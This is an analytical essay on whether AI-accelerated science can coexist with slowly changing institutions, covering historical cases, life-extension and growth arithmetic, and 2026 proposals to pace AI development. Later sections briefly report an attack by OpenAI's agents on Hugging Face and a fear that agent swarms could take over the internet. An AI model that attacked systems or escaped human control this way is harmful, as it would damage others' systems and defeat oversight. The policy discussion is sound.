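In Huntington's formula, institutions that fail to keep up are dangerous only if the other terms don't compensate. Rapid economic growth reduces instability, provided it doesn't increase mobilization just as fast. This gives some support to Altman's hope that a world getting richer quickly will cope with lost jobs. But if AI made a country much richer while closing off most careers, economic development would rise and mobility opportunities would collapse, and the formula can't predict which would matter more. The Swing riots fit the theory fairly well, since they were worst where workers couldn't easily find other jobs and few farmworkers could vote.

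The sociologist Charles Tilly, one of Huntington's sharpest critics, complained in *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?* (1973) that Huntington's argument was close to circular, because it is difficult to tell that a country's institutions are too weak until disorder breaks out. Tilly thought that people rebel when they are organized and have something to fight over, such as a new tax, and that rapid change often breaks up the organizations they would need. He and Abdul Qaiyum Lodhi compared French departments in the 19th century and found no sign that the fastest-growing towns had more collective violence. Their comparison directly tested whether fast change causes disorder, but only for one country and one kind of change.

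Adam Przeworski and colleagues tested a related idea, that rapid growth endangers democracy, in *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996). Using data on 135 countries from 1950 to 1990, they found that democracies were more likely to survive when their economies grew quickly and more likely to collapse when their economies shrank. But they measured growth for whole countries, and technology can make a country richer while ruining a large group within it.

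Other critics objected to Huntington's politics. He cared more about how effectively a country was governed than whether it was a democracy, and he grouped the Soviet Union with the United States and Britain as countries whose governments really governed. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, after years of economic stagnation. A political system can evidently fail because it changes too little, even when society isn't changing very fast.

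### Fast growth without revolution

Japan is probably the best example of very fast change under a stable government. Its economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year from the mid-1950s to 1973, while millions of people left farming for factories and offices. The Liberal Democratic Party governed without interruption from 1955 to 1993, under a constitution that nobody has amended since it took effect in 1947. In 1960, huge protests against a security treaty with the United States led the prime minister to resign, but the treaty remained in force and the party stayed in power.

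Taiwan grew almost as fast. The Nationalist Party ruled it under martial law from 1949 to 1987, then gradually allowed competitive elections and peacefully gave up the presidency when it lost in 2000. So Taiwan changed its form of government without a revolution. But the earlier calm depended partly on the secret police and on imprisoning dissidents, which isn't what most readers of optimistic essays have in mind.

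South Korea is a much weaker counterexample. Farming, forestry and fishing employed about 63 percent of its workers in 1963 and about 18 percent in 1990. During that period President Park Chung-hee, who had taken power in a coup in 1961, gave himself nearly unlimited powers, and his intelligence chief shot him dead in 1979. Another general then seized control, and in 1980 soldiers killed many protesters in Gwangju. After mass demonstrations in 1987, the government agreed to direct presidential elections. The economy grew rapidly through most of this, so fast growth doesn't require calm politics, and a forecaster could have predicted the industrial growth correctly but missed the political turmoil.

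All three countries had redistributed farmland from landlords to tenants by the early 1950s, before most of their rapid growth. The reform gave millions of rural families something to lose in a revolution and weakened the landlords, who might have resisted change. It probably helped, although American military protection and growing export markets helped too. If it did, these countries benefited from changing their societies deliberately and early, instead of waiting for growth to force them to.

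American homes got electricity almost as quickly as factories did. About a third of homes had it in 1920 and about two thirds in 1930. This did not cause a political revolution. Private companies neglected the countryside, so in 1935 the federal government created an agency to lend money for rural power lines, and by the early 1950s about nine in ten farms had electricity. Also in 1935, Congress passed a law to break up the largest electricity holding companies, some of which had collapsed in the Depression and ruined their investors. These were big changes, but they came through elections and ordinary legislation. The Depression changed American politics in the 1930s far more than electricity did, and it began when most city homes already had power.

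### The problem of selecting cases

People who write about technology and upheaval tend to start with events such as the Reformation, the First World War and the rise of the Nazis, which are famous because they were disasters or turning points. A historian who looks for a new technology from around the same time will usually find one. The political scientist Barbara Geddes warned in a 1990 article that choosing cases by their outcome can make almost anything look like a cause. To estimate how often rapid technical change destabilizes politics, a researcher would need a list of all the rapid changes, including less dramatic ones such as refrigerators and shipping containers. Nobody has a complete list, and it isn't obvious what counts as a single technology or as rapid change.

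The studies by Rubin, Adena and the others partly avoid this problem, because each includes many places where little happened. Caprettini and Voth's data include the 86 percent of parishes that had no riot. But the researchers still chose to study printing in the Reformation and radio in Nazi Germany, and a careful study showing that, for example, the sewing machine had no effect on elections would attract fewer readers. Counterexamples have the same weakness. Economists know Japan and Taiwan well because their growth succeeded, and a country where political collapse stopped growth early would not appear on a list of fast-growing countries.

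The delays also vary too much to give a usable forecast. Printing took 67 years to contribute to a political crisis, the threshing machine 44 and German radio about ten. The shortening of the delays could easily be chance, because there are only three cases and historians chose them for their drama. In each case the political change took much less time than the delay before it, so decades of calm after an invention are weak evidence that calm will continue.

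None of these technologies improved nearly as fast as the essays describe. Book prices fell by 2.4 percent a year, while Altman says the cost of AI falls tenfold a year. Even at its fastest, Japan's economy grew at half the 20 percent a year that Amodei calls a dream scenario for developing countries. The historical record is not enough to tell whether much faster change would cause more upheaval or make everyone rich before they had time to organize against it.

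History is a better guide to which kinds of technology cause political trouble. The inventions in these cases changed who could reach a mass audience, whose work was worth paying for, or how quickly an army could move. Medicine has been much less disruptive. Antibiotics and vaccines saved millions of lives in the 20th century, and it is hard to name a government that fell because of them. If Amodei's compressed century consisted only of cures, history would give little reason to expect political turmoil. But the AI he expects to find the cures could also write propaganda, replace office workers and help plan wars.

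## Whether fast science and a slow society fit together

Cures alone might leave politics fairly calm, but Amodei's list contains more than cures. It also has a doubled lifespan, full control over reproduction, treatments for everyday bad moods and, as a dream scenario, economic growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries. It is hard to see how all this could happen within a decade to a society that otherwise carried on as before. candide-guevara (2025), in *Thoughts on Machines of Loving Grace*, complains that Amodei treats society as a collection of loosely connected pieces, ignores second-order effects and ends up contradicting himself. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

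1. The promised advances include very long lives, control over reproduction, treatments for mood and very fast growth.
2. Families, pensions, careers, elections and the law all depend on how long people live, when they have children, how they feel and what they earn.
3. The advances will be in wide use within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.
4. So society can't keep to its usual course during those years.

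This incoherence argument needs no historical evidence that inventions cause upheaval. It only needs the parts of the forecast to conflict with one another.

### Doubts about the premises

A defender of the essays could reply that nobody promised quite so much. Amodei says that 20 percent growth won't happen by default, and Altman's essays contain no such list of medical advances. The prediction of a doubled lifespan also has weak support. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* gives American figures of 49.2 years in 1900 and 77.9 in 2007, a rise of 58 percent, and finds that gains after age 65 were quite slow and probably getting slower. The 20th-century gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, as Amodei acknowledges, and a country where few people die young can't repeat that. He extrapolates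 anyway, arguing that long trends often continue by new means.

Dropping the prediction of a doubled lifespan would make the forecast more coherent but much less remarkable. Amodei says he means his predictions "earnestly and sincerely", so it seems fair to hold him to them.

Amodei expects better mental health to ease many problems that seem political or economic. He notes that people with better mental health are less likely to support authoritarian leaders, and he counts on this to strengthen democracy. If he is right, a really effective treatment for fear or anger would affect elections within one or two cycles. But perhaps institutions depend only loosely on biology, since tens of millions of people already take antidepressants and no constitution has changed as a result.

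The timing of careers depends even more directly on when people can have children. If women could safely have a first child at fifty, many couples would no longer have to fit their education, first promotions and children into the same fifteen years. Births might fall for a while as people postponed having children, and school enrollment would then drop five or six years later.

The premise about wide use is the easiest to reject, since most inventions spread slowly, but rejecting it implies that the cures would spread slowly too. Rejecting it for only some of the advances would be more promising. The least disruptive treatments might spread first, since nearly everyone wants a cure for cancer but many people object to selecting embryos. This picture is coherent, though uneven use could cause its own problems. Amodei worries that people who refuse AI's benefits could fall further behind and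 become an underclass.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion might not follow. An advance can arrive within ten years but have most of its social effects much later, and life extension is the best example.

### Living to 150

Suppose everyone lives to exactly 75, works from 20 to 65, and marries and has children at 30. The table shows what would change if people lived to 150 and did everything else at the same ages.

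| | Life of 75 years | Life of 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| Workers per retired person | 4.5 | About 0.5 |
| Age at which people inherit from their parents | 45 | 120 |
| Length of a marriage that lasts until death | 45 years | 120 years |
| Time on the bench for a judge who starts at 50 and serves for life | 25 years | 100 years |
| Share of adults replaced each year | 1.8% | 0.8% |

Everyone would have to work until about age 126 to restore the original ratio of workers to retired people. That is more plausible if people stay healthy. *Faster Increases in Human Life Expectancy Could Lead to Slower Population Aging* compares the usual definition of old age, being 65 or over, with another, having fewer than 15 years left to live. Under the second definition, Germany's population ages more slowly when life expectancy rises faster.

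A pension system could use the same definition, but only if legislators adopted it and workers accepted it. Cato Unbound's *Nature Knew What It Was Doing* (2007) objects that even healthy, affluent people usually want to retire, and that people whose work is drudgery want to even more.

Inheritance would mostly stop for a long time. Someone who would have inherited at 45 would wait another 75 years, and a fortune growing by 3 percent a year would be nine times as large by then. Many families now rely on inherited money to buy a home or pay for old age, so governments would face pressure to tax large estates while their owners were still alive.

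Marriage would change more gradually. If couples had a constant 1 percent chance of divorcing each year, 64 percent of marriages would survive 45 years but only 30 percent would survive 120. Real couples are less likely to divorce the longer they have been together, so this exaggerates the drop. Still, promising to stay together until death would be a much bigger commitment, and some couples might prefer a marriage with a fixed term.

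The US Supreme Court has nine justices who serve for life. With the careers in the table, a seat would become vacant about every three years in the short-lived society and every eleven years in the long-lived one. In the long-lived society, most presidents would appoint nobody in a four-year term, and each appointment would affect the court for a century. Fixed terms would be the obvious remedy but would probably require a constitutional amendment, which 38 states would have to approve.

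Most of the effects of a doubled lifespan would come long after Amodei's ten years, which he concedes may be too short even to confirm the doubling. If the treatment arrived in year seven, a patient who took it at 70 would be only 73 in year ten. About 2.3 million of the roughly 60 million Americans over 65 die each year. Even if the treatment prevented all of those deaths for three years, it would add only about 7 million people to that age group, an increase of a little more than a tenth.

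Smaller improvements in health also change a population slowly. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares the UN's population projections for 2050 with projections that give each country Japan's death rates. With those rates, Brazil would have 248 million people instead of 231 million.

The timing therefore gives the defender of a slow society a good reply, but some effects would come early. Inheritances would stop as soon as people stopped dying. The Supreme Court would normally get three or four new justices in ten years. If an early treatment kept all the current ones in their seats, the effect on American law could be large well before anyone turned 150.

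People also act on what they expect. An insurer that sells pensions for life has to guess how long its customers will live, and a 60-year-old has to decide whether to retire, so neither can wait decades for proof. De Grey (2004) argued in *Escape Velocity* that the prospect of extreme life extension matters early because modest success could lead to far greater success. The title refers to the idea that each treatment might keep people alive long enough to benefit from the next. Amodei uses the same term and thinks most people alive today might be able to live as long as they want, though he doesn't guarantee it. People could change their plans within months if biomarkers of aging persuaded them that he was right.

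Many of these changes would make society slower. Judges would stay in office longer, property would change hands less often, and public opinion would change less through generational turnover. In this example, society could not keep changing at its usual pace, but the result may be closer to paralysis than to upheaval.

### Growth of 20 percent a year

Fast growth has much quicker effects. Amodei writes that 20 percent growth a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years. He puts African income at about $2,000 a head. If income per head grew by 20 percent a year, then after n years it would be:

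income per head = $2,000 × 1.2ⁿ

This gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure was about $13,000 when he wrote, so he is roughly right about ten years but far off about five. Reaching that figure in five years would take growth of about 45 percent a year.

But Amodei's 20 percent is the growth rate of the whole economy, and the population of sub-Saharan Africa grows by about 2.5 percent a year, so income per head would grow by about 17 percent a year (1.2 divided by 1.025). After ten years it would be about $9,700, or three quarters of China's, and it would take almost twelve years to reach that country's level.

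He adds that much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current American level, which he puts at about $75,000 per person. To pass it in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,100 per person, even with no population growth. India starts at roughly $2,500 and would reach only about $15,500.

No large economy has come close to this pace for long. Devex's *The critical role of outperforming emerging economies in poverty reduction* identifies seven economies, including China and South Korea, in which income per head grew by at least 3.5 percent a year from 1965 to 2016. At 3.5 percent a year, income takes 53 years to grow by a factor of 6.2, compared with ten years in Amodei's scenario. At about 10 percent, the East Asian growth rate he takes as a precedent, it would take 19 years.

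China Daily's *China offers blueprint for Africa’s rise* reports that the economist Jeffrey Sachs thinks Africa's economy could grow by 8 to 10 percent a year, about twice the current rate, for the next 40 years. The few countries that have grown by more than 20 percent for several years in a row, such as Guyana since 2020, mostly did it by starting to pump oil.

Economists who study bottlenecks would expect much less growth from AI. Charles Jones notes that growth stayed at about 2 percent a year through the arrival of electricity, semiconductors and the internet. In Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, the economist Ben Jones uses the weak-link argument to reject a forecast of growth at about ten times the last century's typical rate. In simulations by the research institute RAND, an economy in which AI could completely replace human workers grew on average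 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one in which AI only assisted them, and RAND treats its results as an upper bound. These arguments are weaker for poor countries, which can grow quickly by copying what rich ones already do, but they are a good reason to treat the scenario as a dream.

If the dream came true, society would have to change too. Amodei attributes half of the 20 percent growth to better economic decisions made with AI, and he imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers". (He presumably means advisers, since elsewhere he doubts that governments would or should hand over economic policy to an AI.) For this half of the growth, governments would have to change how they make policy within a few years, and he admits that some people will be skeptical.

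The other half would come from AI-accelerated technologies spreading through the economy. In poor countries, that kind of growth usually means people leaving farms, moving to cities and taking jobs their parents never had. Much of the growth is itself social change, so the change can't come decades later, as most effects of a longer lifespan would. An economy could perhaps grow without this change if foreign companies ran automated mines and factories that employed almost nobody. GDP would rise fast and village life might continue as before, but most people wouldn't get the prosperity Amodei wants for them.

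Rich countries would have a different problem. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Amodei thinks AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. That should easily pay for pensions, but payroll taxes, which provide most of Social Security's income, depend on wages. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and finds that the share of income going to labor eventually approaches zero. Despite the growth, Congress would have to find something else to tax long before that point.

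### If AI can do biology, why not politics?

Powerful AI would be able to write, argue and plan as well as any biologist, and legislators, lawyers and political organizers rely mainly on the same skills. Biologists also have to wait for cells to grow, a delay that politics doesn't have. Anyone who expects AI to speed up science but not politics therefore has to explain why.

Amodei hopes AI will also help dissidents organize and citizens find common ground. In *Human by Law*, Rinehart (2026) describes a similar suggestion by Zuckerberg, who writes that society would be worse if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but that justice would be fairer and more efficient if everyone had one. Rinehart thinks this reflects an engineer's dream of a world without friction, lawyers or law, and expects legal prohibitions to limit what AI can do.

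Some lawmaking already involves AI. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Schneier notes that a legislator or an assistant can use it to draft a bill without any change in procedure, and that a Brazilian municipality passed the first known AI-written law in 2023. In *AI-Generated Law*, he discusses using AI to write laws in the United Arab Emirates and a US senator's proposal to use it to write federal law.

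Writing a law is only a small part of making one, because people also have to accept it, including those who voted against it. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) argues that the great strength of civic institutions is their ability to adapt while keeping their legitimacy, and that they do this through relationships between people. An AI could draft a thousand excellent bills overnight, but members of Congress couldn't read them all by morning, and voters wouldn't know what had been done in their name.

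Biologists can sometimes replace a slow experiment with a quick one, such as a blood test that predicts how long a patient will live, but there is no such substitute for consent. Even if an AI could predict perfectly how someone would vote, that person would not have agreed to anything. People may also want time to change their minds, and a government that acted on the prediction would take that time away.

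This reply explains why some political decisions would stay slow, but large parts of politics could still speed up. The UAE is a federation of monarchies where voters don't directly elect legislators, so its rulers can use AI to change the law faster without waiting for much consent. If democracies had to compete with governments like that, they might feel pressure to speed up too.

Lawsuits and campaigns don't need everyone's consent either. If both sides of a lawsuit had superintelligent lawyers, each could file ten times as many arguments, but one human judge would still have to decide the case. The better justice Zuckerberg describes would then depend on whether the judge also used AI and whether the losing side accepted the result. Organizers could assemble a movement in days and then wait years for a new law. Only part of society would be slow in that case. People's demands would speed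 up while the official response did not, and Huntington thought that mismatch was dangerous.

Restrepo's model suggests one way slow politics could coexist with fast growth. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. The economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. If legislating were supplementary, parliaments could keep their old pace without slowing growth. But laws on clinical trials, land and electricity can slow growth, so politics is at least partly a bottleneck. Companies would then have a strong incentive to automate or get around it.

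### Families and lakes again

The incoherence argument doesn't apply to Altman's prediction that people in the 2030s will still love their families, express their creativity, play games and swim in lakes, because people could do all four even in a society with 120-year marriages and an AI finance minister.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, argues that this sets a very low bar, because people did the same things in 1000 BCE and plausibly in 100,000 BCE. He thinks the line means little more than that people will be alive.

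People have loved their families under pharaohs, kings, dictators and elected governments, so they seem about equally likely to love them in the future whether institutions stay the same or change completely. If the chance is 99 percent in both cases, learning that people will love their families gives no reason to expect one case over the other.

Altman still deserves some credit. He calls these the most important ways in which life may stay the same, and many people would agree that love matters more than the form of government. The line also has some content, since it rules out extinction and a future in which people lose interest in one another.

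But institutions strongly affect whether people can enjoy the things on Altman's list. Laws determine who may use a lake, and an employer or a benefits office may decide who has a free afternoon to swim in it.

### Which readings survive

The forecast that technology will change fast while society changes slowly is plausible only in a limited form. For ten years, people could have much better medicine and live under almost unchanged constitutions, particularly if the treatments came late in the decade and the most controversial ones spread slowly. But working life could not stay as it was with 20 percent growth, and effective mood treatments could not be widely used without some of the political effects that Amodei himself predicts. Zvi asks whether Altman has an actual model of the future he describes, and Altman's essay doesn't provide one.

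Holding society fixed for the sake of exposition is still legitimate. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* offers a useful test for it. The essay accepts models with a narrow focus if the modeler states the assumptions and makes clear where they apply, but objects when people present the results as a forecast. As an illustration, it imagines an analysis that depends on ten assumptions, any one of which could overturn the result if it were false. If each has a 60 percent chance of being true, all ten are true only 0.6 percent of the time. (This treats the assumptions as independent, and real ones often stand or fall together.)

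Amodei passes this test when he asks how much the world would change if AI accelerated only biology. His pension example, from the same passage, fails it because it depends on an unstated assumption about the retirement age.

A goal can also be incoherent if its parts conflict. Nobody can sensibly aim for lives of 150 years, retirement at 65 and today's payroll taxes all at once. But it makes sense to want cures quickly and other changes at a pace people can tolerate. A government could pursue that by raising the pension age early or limiting how long judges serve. Both would be deliberate political changes, and limiting judges' terms might require a constitutional amendment before the cures had extended anyone's life.

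## The same split seen as a danger

Some people expect technology to advance faster than politics and think this is bad. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the term "asymmetric acceleration" for technology speeding up while human decision-making and institutions do not. Legislators, judges and voters would then have less time for each decision. The chief executives, by contrast, have often presented slow change in daily life as reassuring.

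This forecast depends on fewer assumptions than the comforting one, because a single rushed, bad decision could cause a catastrophe, while a calm decade requires nearly every important institution to cope.

### A century of history in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger by imagining that all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Pilots would cross the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, and astronauts would walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later.

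Political events speed up too. The Second World War lasts about seven months. As the European empires break up, thirty new states write constitutions within a year. The Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, starts in October 1926, and the United States drops one on Hiroshima three months later. After that, the world comes close to nuclear war more than once a year on average.

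The Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, lasted 13 days in October 1962. In the compressed century it would last 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

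If everything sped up equally, including thought, the same history would simply take less time. The danger comes from the difference in speeds. In a second version of the experiment, the same inventions arrive over a century of normal length, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress would force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Their examples include how to control new weapons, how to stop whoever controls superintelligence from seizing power, and what rights to give digital minds. They don't argue that rapid progress would be worse than slow progress overall.

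### How far the analogy holds

Robert Kennedy's remark fits the evidence from 1962. His memoir makes him look more cautious than the White House tapes do, but the tapes confirm that on the first day the president and many of his advisers leaned toward bombing the missile sites. They settled on a naval blockade only after days of argument, and they might well have bombed if they'd had only a day to decide.

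Faster technology alone would not have cut the crisis to 31 hours, though. Some deadlines depended on machinery, such as how soon Soviet crews could get the missiles ready to fire, but others depended on how long Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took to decide, and both would still have needed days. So the compressed timetable is most realistic for dangers in which no human has to act, such as a cyberattack by AI agents.

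Technology can also give people more time. In 1962, the US government needed about twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement, and the next year the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line. But more time doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 1914, Europe's governments had more than five weeks between the assassination and the general war.

A real acceleration would also bring better tools. If AI advisers let officials analyze a crisis three times as fast, 31 hours would be enough for analysis that used to take nearly four days. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such advisers to help significantly, but they think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions. Institutions also learn by trial and error over people's lifetimes, which would be much too slow.

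The most serious gap in the analogy is that it doesn't account for officials who can't keep up and may let AI decide more for them. The thought experiment keeps the same people in charge and only gives them less time. Arkhipov was useful in 1962 because he could refuse. In June 2026, Amodei warned that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to question. The thought experiment probably exaggerates how much every deadline would shrink, but it leaves out the possibility that people like Arkhipov would no longer be involved.

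### How the chief executives came to stress the danger

Anthropic had already expressed this worry around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, four months after *Machines of Loving Grace*, when it wrote that "we must accelerate our actions to match accelerating AI progress". Amodei's 2026 essays made the mismatch a main theme.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January, Amodei imagines that a country of 50 million people appears around 2027. All of them are more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as everyone else. He asks what a national security adviser should fear. The country might have hostile aims, work for terrorists or put a dictator in power. Even if it were peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment or destabilize the world by changing it too quickly.

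MacAskill and Moorhouse describe people falling behind events, while Amodei describes them falling behind a rival, which could be worse because a rival can exploit their slowness. Yet his remedy in January was modest. He wanted governments to intervene as "surgically" as possible, starting with limited rules but leaving room for much stronger ones if the evidence of danger grew.

By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay with the Treebeard comparison, Amodei judged that governments' first steps were at least a year behind AI. He asked for binding safety tests and for government power to block dangerous models, modeled on aviation regulation. Of these essays, this one is the most critical of slow politics, but it is also hopeful that politics could speed up. Amodei described an "aspirational but realistic" future in which a broad coalition gets sensible policies adopted "much faster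 than usual" because the risks are now visible and the public is alarmed.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July appeal from AI company employees to the US government, now has 1,386 signatories. One of them, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, comments that AI is progressing at a rate society might not be ready for.

In September Amodei argued for slowing the technology itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons, AI's growing ability to build better AI and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because studying the safety of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

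His plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay, Hassabis backed it more cautiously, and the Trump White House pushed back.

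On November 30, in Part 2, Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he proposed a "speed limit" law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days, as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January.

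In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published on September 3, Altman also said that AI companies were "sailing in unknown waters" and that such rapid progress called for caution. Nine days later he replied to Amodei's essay. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes him as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit independent evaluators too.

On the day Amodei published Part 2, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show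 that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), whose commentary is also called *People must remain in control of the future*, considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the statement does say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

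The measure OpenAI suggests, perplexity, is a score of how well a model predicts text. But a limit based only on perplexity could miss much of the progress companies make after pretraining, for example by teaching models to use tools. In early 2025, Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements were worth a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

### Speeding up, slowing down or deciding early

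People who fear the gap can try to make institutions faster, make technology slower or settle some questions before they become urgent. Suppose AI that can help design a dangerous virus is two years away, and passing a law to deal with it would take three. Legislators could work 50% faster, companies could delay the AI by a year, or legislators could start a year before they had convincing evidence. Any of these would close the gap, but they have different drawbacks.

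In June, Amodei's main hope was that institutions would become faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to remove rules that make it hard for officials to use advanced AI. But a legislature that decides in a day has the problem Robert Kennedy described, even if it chose the deadline itself. Removing a delay is safest when people are only waiting, and most dangerous when they need the time to change their minds. Altman seems to accept some delay. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes him as writing that AI companies must work within the democratic process, though it will be "messy and slower than we'd like".

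MacAskill and Moorhouse's main recommendation is to decide early. Before AI takes over research, they want governments to spread data centers and chip supplies across democracies, design rules for digital minds and property in space, and make it more likely that responsible people control the most powerful AI. Some agreements may be possible only at that stage. As long as nobody knows who will end up with the most powerful AI, countries have a reason to accept power-sharing rules that the eventual winner would refuse.

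The COVID vaccines provide a much smaller example. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they have to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. If they had given notice before the results arrived, the rule would not have caused any delay.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy that applies this idea to superintelligence. The United States would keep its options open by spending money now, for instance on technology to verify future agreements and on "break-glass" plans for crises.

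People who decide early may prepare for the wrong danger. Amodei writes that if Anthropic gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, it may well spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on ones that hardly matter and miss some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own list much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Plans that apply only if a certain event happens are safer, provided officials can tell when it has happened.

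Slowing the technology gives people more time for everything else, including making better plans, but it also delays the technology's benefits. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so if a four-month delay in AI also delayed a cure for most cancers by four months, two or three million more people could die. The number would be lower if medical researchers could make good use of existing models in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore shows that speed has a downside too, but not that slower is better.

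### How much time the pacing proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research on better methods continues while the big training run is on hold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this slightly underestimates the delay but considers the 14-day wait more important, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research.

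The waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies to each new model. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence. The table shows how long each measure would delay three milestones.

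| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

These figures are very uncertain, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation because they come from the same AI Futures Project model. Even so, 126 days is far short of the year or two Amodei said he wanted. California took about four months to sue OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, so 126 days might be enough time for a prosecutor to act but not for a legislature.

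Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but after Part 2 he revised that estimate to 85, while Häggström himself wants the car to stop.

The AI Futures Project also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than America's lead. If China refused a deal, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei answers that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not get it first, and that companies can build it safely. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. A modest slowdown by democracies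 might be enough if the research takes one or two years, but if it takes ten, hardly any plan works without China's cooperation.

### Who should set the pace

Amodei points out that banks sometimes have government supervisors working alongside their staff, and he wants AI companies to accept evaluators in the same way. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the law requires them and the government can impose heavy fines. Without that legal backing, he expects evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed. He argues that evaluators paid well by Anthropic's funders won't be independent, and that evaluators earning a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a shorter post, adds that Amodei's moral concerns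 and his self-interest can't be aligned.

Part 2 addresses some of this. Amodei now wants a law that requires evaluators and outside testing and lets the government block models before release and inside the company. Lifland supports these ideas. He sees many huge problems with letting officials make such judgments but prefers that to trusting companies to judge their own risks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and companies should remain liable for harm they cause.

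Karpf also complains that Anthropic supports regulation only when it gives the company an advantage. This complaint fits the rule on evaluators, since Anthropic had already agreed to have them. It fits the speed limit less well, because the proposed wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. But Anthropic could still help write a law that suits it, so Karpf's worry about who makes the rules remains.

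Others doubt that the companies mean it. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) noted on September 28 that the companies had agreed to pace the frontier and then released several stronger models, though Anthropic has since delayed one. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Part 2 came out, according to Parekh. Investors apparently didn't expect the slowdown to be very expensive, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

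Stephen Downes doubted that the measures Amodei proposed in September matched the danger. He also pointed to Anthropic's earlier argument that a pause by one company alone would let another take the lead but "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing". That argument is a good reason to want a law, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not pause.

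### Whether the 2024 and 2026 texts contradict each other

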